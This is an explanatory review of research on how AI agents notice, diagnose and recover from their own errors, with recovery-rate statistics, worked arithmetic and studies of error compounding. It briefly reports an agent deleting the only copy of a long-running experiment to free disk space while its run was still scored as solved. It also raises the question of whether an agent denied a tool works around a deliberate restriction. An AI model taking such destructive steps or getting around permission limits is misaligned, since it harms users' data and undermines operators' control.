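# How AI agents behave after they make an error: noticing, backtracking and recovery

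## Errors, recovery and how agents work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses what to do next. People use agents to repair software, operate web browsers and desktop programs, and analyse scientific data. A run can take anywhere from a few steps to a couple of hundred, and in a long run the agent usually makes a mistake, such as clicking in the wrong field, editing the wrong file or misreading an instruction. Sometimes the agent notices the mistake and fixes it, but it can also carry on, and the task may then fail many steps later or be completed with some damage along the way.

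Researchers have started to measure how often agents notice their errors, backtrack and recover, and their results differ a good deal. Part of the disagreement is about how agents behave, and part comes from what each study counts as an error and as a recovery.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and a harness, the program that runs the tools and assembles the text the model sees at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how they work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with its own instructions and a list of tools. The model can then request a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of requesting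 a tool call.

Anthropic gives a short worked case in the documentation for its own agent software. The user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. In the first turn the agent runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads the source file and the test file. In the third it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth it reports the fix. (The three failing tests at the start are not the agent's error, of course. They are the job.)

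The ordered record of such a run is its trajectory. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the trajectory up to step t as

τ≤t = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where each a is an action, each o is the observation that comes back, and each r is the agent's reasoning, where the record includes it. The next action then follows

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τ≤t)

The model, π, draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal g and on everything so far, including the wrong steps. A mistaken command and its output are part of the context, the text the model can see, and help determine what comes next.

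A mistake's effects outside the context, such as a deleted file, remain whatever the context contains. When a run approaches the context's maximum size, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step that both companies call compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction. The record of an early mistake could presumably be lost the same way, while the altered files stay as they are.

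### Errors and failures

Engineers distinguished errors from failures long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. The paper notes that many errors never cause a failure.

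Duan and colleagues apply this to agents almost unchanged. They define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, and they include misread requirements, wrong tool calls, unsupported assumptions and repeated actions that make no progress. For an agent, the most important failure is ending a run without completing the task.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of error in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to something in that step, so just looking at a file doesn't count. The step must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. It must also take the task away from any path that could still solve it. Read literally, the last condition would make recovery impossible, but they allow for a later step that offsets the error, so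 the run can still succeed.

An agent that flips between two product pages without learning anything new makes an error by the first definition but probably not by the second. Since the second definition leaves out many of the harmless slips, it should give a lower recovery rate even if the agents behave identically.

Recovery means that the error, or its effect on the task, is gone. An agent that recovers may still fail the task because it makes another mistake or runs out of steps. An agent can also pass without fixing its mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that the benchmark scored as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space while building a project and made room by clearing the largest directory it could find.

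### The four stages of recovery

To recover, an agent normally has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, undo the error or work around it, and resume the task. In a flight search from ReInBench, a collection of agent runs that Duan and colleagues built, the agent does all of this in a few steps. At step 3 it tries to select the departure field on the Delta Air Lines website but selects the browser's address bar instead. At step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the Delta site at step 8 to resume the search.

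**Noticing.** The agent noticed its error two steps after the wrong click, and nothing in the loop guaranteed that it would. Typing into an address bar is a valid action, so it was unlikely to produce an error message. The evidence was on the screen, where the letters were in the wrong place. Explicit errors are easier to catch because the environment reports them, with an error message or a failing test. Silent errors give no visible sign when they occur, and some would escape even a careful look at the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays identical.

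After noticing an error, an agent still needs to find its cause. It could see that its flight search has not started but blame the website, reload the page and click in the same wrong spot. In this case, it needs to connect the problem with the address bar. Duan and colleagues do not time diagnosis separately from noticing. They date recognition to the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or acts to correct it.

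**Undoing or rerouting.** The agent in the example went back to the airline's site. Entering the departure airport a different way would also have counted as recovery, since Duan and colleagues accept either an effective rollback or a valid alternative path. Bang and colleagues distinguish three responses to a wrong state. The agent can continue from that state and try to correct course. The harness can reset the environment and replay the earlier actions, though this is often infeasible on a live website or a real computer. Or the agent can restore an earlier state through its own actions and continue from there.

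Hidden changes, like the one to the configuration file, make it harder to verify that a state has been restored. Bang and colleagues test this by running the same later actions from the restored state and checking that they still produce the original result.

Reopening the Delta site at step 8 corrects the error, but the agent still has to find a flight. To resume, it has to remember what it was searching for and, if the page has lost its earlier entries, fill them in again. The agent recognized the error two steps after the wrong click and reopened the site three steps later, so the detour took five steps.

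Agents do not always pass through every stage. Duan and colleagues describe a shopping agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet keeps switching between their pages. It eventually picks the right product without ever showing any sign of having noticed the loop. Agents can also notice an error and fail to recover. Rahman and colleagues report that software-engineering agents tend to miss their own mistakes but recover anyway through feedback from the environment, while computer-use agents tend to notice their mistakes and stay stuck.

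### Four kinds of tool error

When a tool call fails outright, the failure is added to the model's context as more text. The right next step depends on what went wrong. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort these failures into four kinds in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, which reports experiments on the form in which error messages reach a model.

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
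| Transient | A data service is briefly unavailable (HTTP 503) | Repeat the same call, if repeating is safe |
| Fixable | An edit fails because the text to replace is empty | Call again with the corrected value |
| Unrecoverable by the agent | A data service refuses access because the request lacks a token (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a command ends with a non-zero exit code | Depends on the context: another path, another command or a report |

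The condition on the first row matters when, for example, a payment call times out. The agent cannot tell from the timeout whether the payment went through, and repeating the call may charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues would therefore limit the advice to retry to calls that only read data, calls that have the same effect whether they run once or twice, and calls to systems that guarantee to filter out duplicates. In every other case, someone has to check the outcome of the first call before making a second.

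The third row is hard to score. An agent that stops and reports an obstacle it cannot get past has done the right thing, but a benchmark that counts only completed tasks would mark it down. ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures that Woo and colleagues use, awards a pass under a permanent fault when the model stops, so a pass there does not mean the task was finished.

The point at which an error becomes "unrecoverable" is also less clear than the table suggests. According to Anthropic, when the harness denies Claude a tool, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. But Woo and colleagues class a permission denial as a case where the agent should stop. A different approach may be a sensible alternative or an attempt to get around a deliberate restriction, and it may not be possible to tell which from the rejection message alone.

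An error's wording is generally a weak guide to whether the failure is temporary or permanent. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that classify failures by their text, but they left out phrases such as "not available" and the common HTTP 404 because programs use them for both. The scheme also applies only where a tool reports a failure, and the "SEA" slip belongs on none of the four rows.

### Two recovery rates from the same runs

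Duan and colleagues count recovery per error. If R errors recover and N do not, the recovery rate is

ρ = R / (R + N)

Rahman and colleagues count per run. They take every run that contains a first mistake and ask whether it went on to solve the task. Both are reasonable things to want to know, and they can give very different numbers. Here is an invented set of ten runs, each with at least one error:

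| Runs | Errors in each run | Recovered in each run | Total errors | Total recovered | Runs that finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | | | **20** | **12** | **3** |

The recovery rate is 60% per error (12 of 20) but 30% per run when runs are scored by final outcome (3 of 10). If a run counts only when the agent recovered from every error, the rate is 40% (4 of 10). All three figures are correct. The per-run rate can also be higher than the per-error rate. If nine runs each have one recovered error and finish the task, and a tenth fails with eleven unrecovered errors, the rate is 45% per error and 90% per run.

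The first direction is more common, though, for a simple arithmetic reason. Suppose an agent recovers from each error with probability p, independently of the others. It then recovers from all k errors in a run with probability pᵏ, which is about 22% when p = 0.6 and k = 3. To recover from all three errors in nine runs out of ten, it would need to recover from about 97% of its errors. These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption, which is one of the points on which the studies differ.

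Smaller counting rules also affect the results. Duan and colleagues count repeated failed attempts at a repair as part of one error, but they count an error that returns after a verified recovery as a new one. An agent that makes the same error five times and recovers each time therefore contributes five recoveries, though a stricter reader might see one unsolved problem. An error counts as "not recovered" if the agent has not recovered from it by the end of the recorded run. A harness can cap the number of turns, and in the auth.ts example a cap of two would have stopped the agent just before its edit. Errors near such a cut-off count as unrecovered even if the agent would have recovered with more turns.

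Duan and colleagues find that agents recover from just over half of errors, while Rahman and colleagues find that agents recover in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. These results need not conflict. The studies used different tasks, models and definitions of an error, but a single set of runs could have produced both figures, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of runs.

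### Three views

The first view is that agents recover from many errors without help, often within a few steps. Duan and colleagues conclude that outside help should go to the errors agents are unlikely to recover from on their own.

Second, Rahman and colleagues find that a step is roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong.

The third view is that agents have the ability to recover but seldom use it. This view rests on two findings. Bang and colleagues found that recovery success rises more than tenfold when a model is explicitly given the task of restoring an earlier state. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected an error far more often when it was presented as someone else's than when it appeared in their own output.

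These views differ on whether agents act on the feedback they get, what happens when there is none, whether a failed attempt that stays in the context warns the model off or leads it to repeat the mistake, and whether agents change course at the right moment. Another question is how long recovery stays possible. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, marks the error that decided a failed run and the later step after which no correct recovery follows. The distance between the two is the time the agent had to recover. Some changes to files and systems may be impossible to undo even if the agent notices the error at once.

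## The view that agents recover from many errors if they are left to continue

An agent gets feedback after every action, so a mistake at one step often becomes apparent at the next. People who hold this view treat errors as an ordinary part of a run. In *Failure as a Process*, only 29% of successful runs were free of observable mistakes. Stopping an agent whenever it made a mistake would therefore end many runs that would have succeeded.

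Duan and colleagues would reserve outside help for errors that agents are unlikely to correct themselves, partly because help may interrupt an agent that is already correcting an error. How good this advice is depends on how many errors agents recover from without help, how quickly they recover, and whether they then finish the task.

### How often and how fast agents recover

In October 2026, Duan and colleagues released ReInBench, which contains 1,259 agent runs and 1,403 errors. They found the errors in existing recordings of agents rather than planting them. Most of the runs, 986, come from OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate desktop and browser applications with a mouse and keyboard. The other 273 come from Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites.

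Two language models read each run independently and marked the errors. For each error, they recorded when it began, when the agent first showed that it had noticed, when the error was gone, and what evidence from the environment would establish that it was gone. Three researchers then checked every label, seeing the models' labels and explanations but not one another's judgments. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run and settled the labels by discussion.

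This is careful work, but errors that both models missed were unlikely to enter the dataset. Such errors are probably also harder for the agent to notice and correct, so the recovery rates are probably somewhat too high.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Recovery rate per error | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
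| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The last column gives unrecovered errors per run, calculated from the published counts. Recovery rate alone is a poor way to rank models. Kimi K2.5 recovers from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it leaves slightly fewer unrecovered in an average run because it makes fewer errors. The newer of the two Claude models leaves about two thirds fewer errors unrecovered per run than the older one, because it makes roughly half as many and recovers from a larger share of them.

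Some of the gap between models could arise because they made errors on different tasks, so Duan and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks where all three desktop models made errors. The rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The difference between the two Claude models was almost unchanged.

Across all the desktop tasks, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors, compared with 32.8% on the web tasks. The web runs also used a different model and harness, so this gap doesn't by itself show that websites are harder to recover on. They also lacked the original screenshots and complete page snapshots, so the annotators had less evidence to confirm recoveries and may have recorded some real ones as failures.

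When agents recovered, they did so quickly, in a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks. They usually took about one step to notice the error, but the time they needed to repair it varied much more. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps on the desktop tasks and 48 on the web tasks.

These medians exclude errors from which the agent never recovered, which matters when deciding how long to wait. Duan and colleagues could time 600 of the desktop recoveries, and the median was two steps. At least 300 of the 1,202 desktop errors, about a quarter, were therefore resolved within two steps. The remaining errors include both slow recoveries and errors the agent will never recover from, and the two may look much the same to an observer.

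In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing its error. It continued the task and the error stopped mattering. Reaching the goal by another route also counts as recovery here, so an agent can recover often even if it seldom restores an earlier state, which is what Bang and colleagues measured.

### Recovery and finishing the task

In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error and had a recorded task result. The agent finished the task in 60.0% of the runs where it recovered from all of its errors, 18.0% of those where it recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where it recovered from none.

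The gap between 60.0% and 20.6% is a correlation, and recovery may not have caused all of it. Easy tasks are easier to finish, and errors in them are easier to correct. A stronger model may correct more errors and finish more tasks, so pooling the models would produce a link even if recovery made no difference to any one of them. Hitting the step limit can also leave both an error uncorrected and the task unfinished. Measuring the effect of recovery would require restarting many runs from the same error, correcting it in half of them, and comparing the results.

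The low figure for partial recovery is understandable, because agents pass many computer tasks only if they get everything right. An agent that enters three wrong values in a spreadsheet and corrects two will still fail unless it also corrects the third.

The comparison is also slightly biased against partial recovery. A run needs at least two errors to count as partial recovery, while a run with no recovery may contain only one. The partial group therefore probably contains more of the difficult runs, which could hide a modest benefit.

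Recovery is also only loosely linked to success. About a fifth of the runs with no recovery succeeded, and 40% of the runs with complete recovery failed.

### Whether one recovery helps with the next

An agent that has corrected one error might handle the next one better. To test this, Duan and colleagues paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run, which gave them 613 pairs. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed.

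Duan and colleagues think the agent may be reusing what worked the first time. That is plausible, since the earlier correction is usually still in the context, but the same gap would appear if agents learned nothing.

Imagine that half of all errors belong to easy types, from which agents recover 90% of the time, and half belong to hard types, from which they recover 20% of the time. The average is 55%, almost exactly ReInBench's desktop rate. Now look only at cases where the agent has already recovered once. About 82% of those involve an easy type, because easy errors are the ones agents recover from. The agent will then recover from a second error of the same type with probability

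0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.20 ≈ 0.77

This imaginary agent has no memory and still reproduces the 76.0%, so the figure is weak evidence that real agents learn within a run, though the calculation doesn't prove that they don't. ReInBench's pairs include only cases where the agent recovered from the earlier error, so they offer no comparison with agents that met the same kind of error without that experience.

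A few repetitive runs could also raise the figure considerably, because an agent that makes and corrects the same mistake five times adds ten same-type pairs, all of them successes.

Recovery times have a similar weakness as evidence. When the agent recovered from both errors in a pair, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs. These figures include ties, which are probably common because the median recovery took two steps. An agent that always needed exactly two steps would score 100% without getting any faster.

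### Longer tasks and repeated mistakes

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, and better recovery from errors may be one reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The researchers estimate it at two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3. They attribute the increase mainly to greater reliability and better reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes.

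Kwa and colleagues read a sample of 31 failed runs from GPT-4 1106 and 32 from o1, a later reasoning model. The agent kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of the GPT-4 failures, but in only 2 of the o1 failures. In one run they describe from a debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and gave up after many attempts to fix it. In another run on that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place and made several bad edits while trying to move it, but then rewrote the whole file and got past the problem.

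The 12 and the 2 are harder to compare because the two models ran in different harnesses. GPT-4's harness asked for one command at a time. The harness for o1 asked for six candidate commands at each step, three of which were meant to ignore the current plan, then had the model score them and ran the best. That procedure probably discourages repetition in any model. The o1 failures also came from harder tasks. Fewer loops did not always mean that the agent recovered, since half of the o1 failures ended with the agent abandoning the task prematurely, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4.

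The time horizon itself can't separate recovery from accuracy. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e and the agent recovers from an error with probability q. The chance of completing n steps without a lasting error is

(1 − e(1 − q))ⁿ

With e at 5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recovery rate of 45.6%, this chance drops to one half after about 25 steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 65.9% it does so after about 40. Halving the number of errors, with recovery at the lower rate, would stretch it to about 51. Better recovery can therefore lengthen tasks considerably, but so can making fewer mistakes. (The formula assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, which is exactly what the rival view denies.)

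Most developers' statements from 2026 also leave it unclear whether agents recover from more errors by themselves or simply make fewer, and all of the figures are self-reported. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the company's most open-ended internal coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, as judged by another Claude model. The report adds that Anthropic's staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year.

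Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 quotes an early tester who saw a third as many tool errors as with the previous model. The tester also says the model "keeps executing through tool failures that used to stop Opus cold", but gives no figure for this recovery, and Anthropic chose which testers to quote. ActuIA's news report *Claude Opus 4.8* covers the model Anthropic released in May 2026. It reports Anthropic's claim that this model is four times less likely than its predecessor to let defects in its own code go unnoticed. The claim is about noticing defects, which an agent must still repair.

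Anthropic finds that people with expertise in the subject of a task recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings when they work with Claude Code, its coding agent. When a session in everyday use gets back on track, the user may therefore be a large part of the reason.

### When outside help makes things worse

The advice to wait makes most sense if intervening can hurt an agent's performance. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this effect by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicts whether the run will fail. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

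The critic rated a step from a failing run as riskier than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time, but its interventions could still sharply lower accuracy. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64.0% correctly without the critic and at most 38.5% with it. Two other models, GLM-4.7 and Qwen-3-8B, at best scored the same with the critic or lost a couple of points.

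A little algebra explains how an accurate critic can hurt. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails unaided, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of unaided successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56% for Qwen-3-8B. Intervention should then help only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. On HotPotQA, even an ideal critic that stepped in only on runs that were going to fail would have gained between 4 and 8 points.

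This supports leaving a competent agent alone, though for a slightly different reason from the one Duan and colleagues give. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent was about to succeed. The critic made the agent abandon a correct answer, rather than interrupting it while it corrected an error. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses a design better suited to testing Duan and colleagues' claim. It applies a fixed recovery operation from a given state and compares the outcome with an unaided continuation from the same state.

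Vasudev and colleagues also tested crude forms of help, with very small critics and mostly generic warnings. More specific guidance may do better. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that gives coding agents targeted corrections. In conversations with a single intervention, agents recovered from 90.93% of misbehaviours, as judged by a language model. Conversations that needed several interventions were grouped separately, so the figure leaves out many of the harder cases. Some of the agents would presumably have recovered without help. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside help usually hinders agents.

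An operator therefore needs a way to tell, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF to do this. It receives the task goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. Several classifiers trained on past recoveries use the text and screenshots to estimate the risk that the agent won't recover, and a language model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction. A formula then combines these outputs.

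The predictions are scored by macro-F1, which measures how well a method identifies both the errors that agents recover from and those they don't, giving the two groups equal weight. ReCoF scores 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. Always predicting recovery would score between about 36% and 40%. Asking a language model to make the prediction scores 68.8%, 72.9% and 61.7%, so ReCoF improves on it by only 1.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

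The biggest improvement is for Kimi K2.5, but it is based on few cases. Judging from the published percentages, its test set seems to contain 55 errors, and the agent did not recover from 18 of them. ReCoF misses about 41% of these unrecovered errors, so an operator who followed it would wait for corrections that the agent never makes. Across the three models, agents would have recovered without help from about three in ten of the errors that ReCoF flags as needing it.

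A live system would probably do worse, because Duan and colleagues give ReCoF the location of the error, whereas an operator would first have to detect it. They also did not intervene based on its predictions, so it is unknown whether doing so would lead agents to finish more tasks.

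## The view that one error makes further errors more likely

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues. If the text so far contains mistakes, a likely continuation may contain more of them. An agent's context holds its own earlier steps, so each wrong step that stays there could make the next one more likely to be wrong. This effect is called context contamination.

Contamination means that an agent becomes less reliable after a mistake. This is a stronger claim than the familiar point that small risks add up. An agent with a constant 1% chance of error at each step will more likely than not make at least one error in 69 steps, but its 70th step is still as reliable as its first. If contamination occurs, an operator who waits for the agent to correct itself may get more errors instead.

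### Snowballing hallucinations

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of the idea. The researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions that the models could not reliably answer without working through them. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

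ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models made these claims to stay consistent with an earlier answer. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the right answer to these checks was "no", so a model that tends to say no would do well on them.

Asking the models to reason before answering cut the error rate to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on questions about connecting flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since both models predate today's reasoning models and neither had tools to check its work.

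### The self-conditioning experiments

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the idea under much tighter control. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after those two words is 57. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

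Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but they got worse as the runs went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the first test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one bad addition did not make every later turn count as an error.

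The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no wrong answers in the history, any decline since the first turn comes from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors are causing the additional decline.

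Both length and errors in the history reduced accuracy. Length affected larger models less, and the largest, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy fell steadily as Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the history. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not remove it.

When Qwen3 models thought before answering, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their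 earlier answers.

Simpler fixes worked less well. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their reasoning were still affected by earlier errors. When the researchers asked models to recheck the total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

A model keeping a running total can ignore its earlier answers unusually easily, because it can add up all the words again. An agent that has edited the wrong file can't ignore the edit so easily. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that the self-conditioning experiments had no environment, so they do not separate the effect of a mistake in the agent's history from the effect of the changes the mistake made to the environment.

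Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the main experiment. They come from searching existing annotations for agents that kept repeating mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

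### Results on newer models

The claim that thinking fixes the problem has held up only partly. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models the same problems with and without incorrect solutions in the context. The incorrect solutions came from other models, and the prompt told each model to check them before writing its own. This table averages the published accuracies over four sets of competition mathematics problems, giving each set equal weight:

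| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two strongest models lost only about two or three points, and chance could account for part of that. The test had only 60 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and Cheng and colleagues had picked problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The smaller models lost far more. GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts improved its accuracy.

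Qwen3-32B lost about 16 points here, although thinking had protected models from the same family in the running-total task. This is probably because a model can keep a running total without looking at its old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues' prompt asked it to examine a failed attempt at the problem it had to solve. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the new answers were closer in structure to the failed attempt than answers written from scratch were. An agent is usually in a similar position, because it has to read its earlier steps to know where the task stands.

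In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) studied errors within a single long answer. They used tasks, such as multiplying matrices, in which each piece of the answer has one correct value. They corrupted pieces the model had already written and measured the effect on later pieces. Earlier errors led to later ones, and the correctness of the whole answer so far mattered more than the correctness of the piece just before. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, but only up to a limit.

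A wrong value can also persist without any further mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger with thinking off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's earlier output by ten. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still off by ten 16 to 20 steps later. With a reminder of the true count before each message, it returned to the correct number in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

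The model added one correctly every time, so the later numbers inherited an earlier error and the error rate did not rise. Sinha and colleagues would score all those later steps as correct. Researchers who compared each number with the true count would find a long string of errors and might mistake it for contamination.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that depend on one another, and argues that the result is evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. A model needs to be about 99.65% accurate on each step to have an even chance of completing 196 steps without an error. However, a run without errors can't show how a model behaves after making one.

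### How errors cluster in real agent runs

Rahman and colleagues measured how errors cluster in 565 software-engineering runs and 1,851 runs in which agents used a command-line terminal (labeled "computer use" in the paper). Under their definition of an error, a reasonable step can count as right even if it builds on an earlier mistake, so many cases like Serval's counter should not count as errors.

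Their stickiness ratio compares the error rate after a wrong step with the error rate after a right one:

S = P(step t is wrong | step t−1 was wrong) / P(step t is wrong | step t−1 was right)

In the software engineering tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong when the previous step was correct and 40.4% when it was wrong, a ratio of 13.7. In the terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, a ratio of 10.9.

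The researchers also looked at what agents did after their first mistake. The agent never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of these runs, and it kept going without correcting it in 72.6%. When nothing was visibly broken, it caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

Noticing the first mistake hardly helped agents recover. Software agents went on to solve the task in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed it, and terminal agents did so in 18% of runs if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Pooling the two kinds of task makes noticing look harmful, because agents noticed most often in the terminal tasks, where they rarely recovered. Language models judged whether the agent had noticed. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on noticing and recovery as directional because the samples are smaller.

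They also had language models label each mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This fits the contamination view, but a later mistake has more mistakes before it, so the models have more chances to label it a consequence.

### A two-state example

A simple model helps to show what a stickiness ratio means for a whole run. Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability a after a right step and b after a wrong one. The average spell of consecutive errors then lasts

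1 / (1 − b)

steps. In a long run the agent starts about as many error spells as it ends, so if w is the share of steps that are wrong, then (1 − w)a = w(1 − b), which gives

w = a / (a + 1 − b)

If a = 0.02 and b = 0.6, the ratio b/a is 30, error spells last 2.5 steps on average, and about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If the chance of an error were always 2%, regardless of earlier errors, 2% of steps would be wrong. In this example, contamination therefore multiplies the number of errors by about 2.4, much less than the ratio of 30.

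| | Error rate after a right step | Error rate after a wrong step | Ratio | Average error spell | Steps wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.0% | 60.0% | 30 | 2.5 steps | 4.8% |
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 | 1.7 steps | 4.8% |
| Terminal tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 | 2.4 steps | 11.2% |

The last two columns apply the formulas to Rahman and colleagues' rates. Their step counts give similar shares of wrong steps, 4.3% for software and 10.9% for the terminal. This agreement only checks the arithmetic, because almost any long record with these rates would give about the same shares, whatever made the errors cluster.

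A better agent can have a higher ratio. If the agent in the illustration halves its error rate after right steps to 1%, the ratio doubles to 60, but the share of wrong steps falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. The chance of a run with no errors doesn't depend on b, because contamination can begin only after the first mistake.

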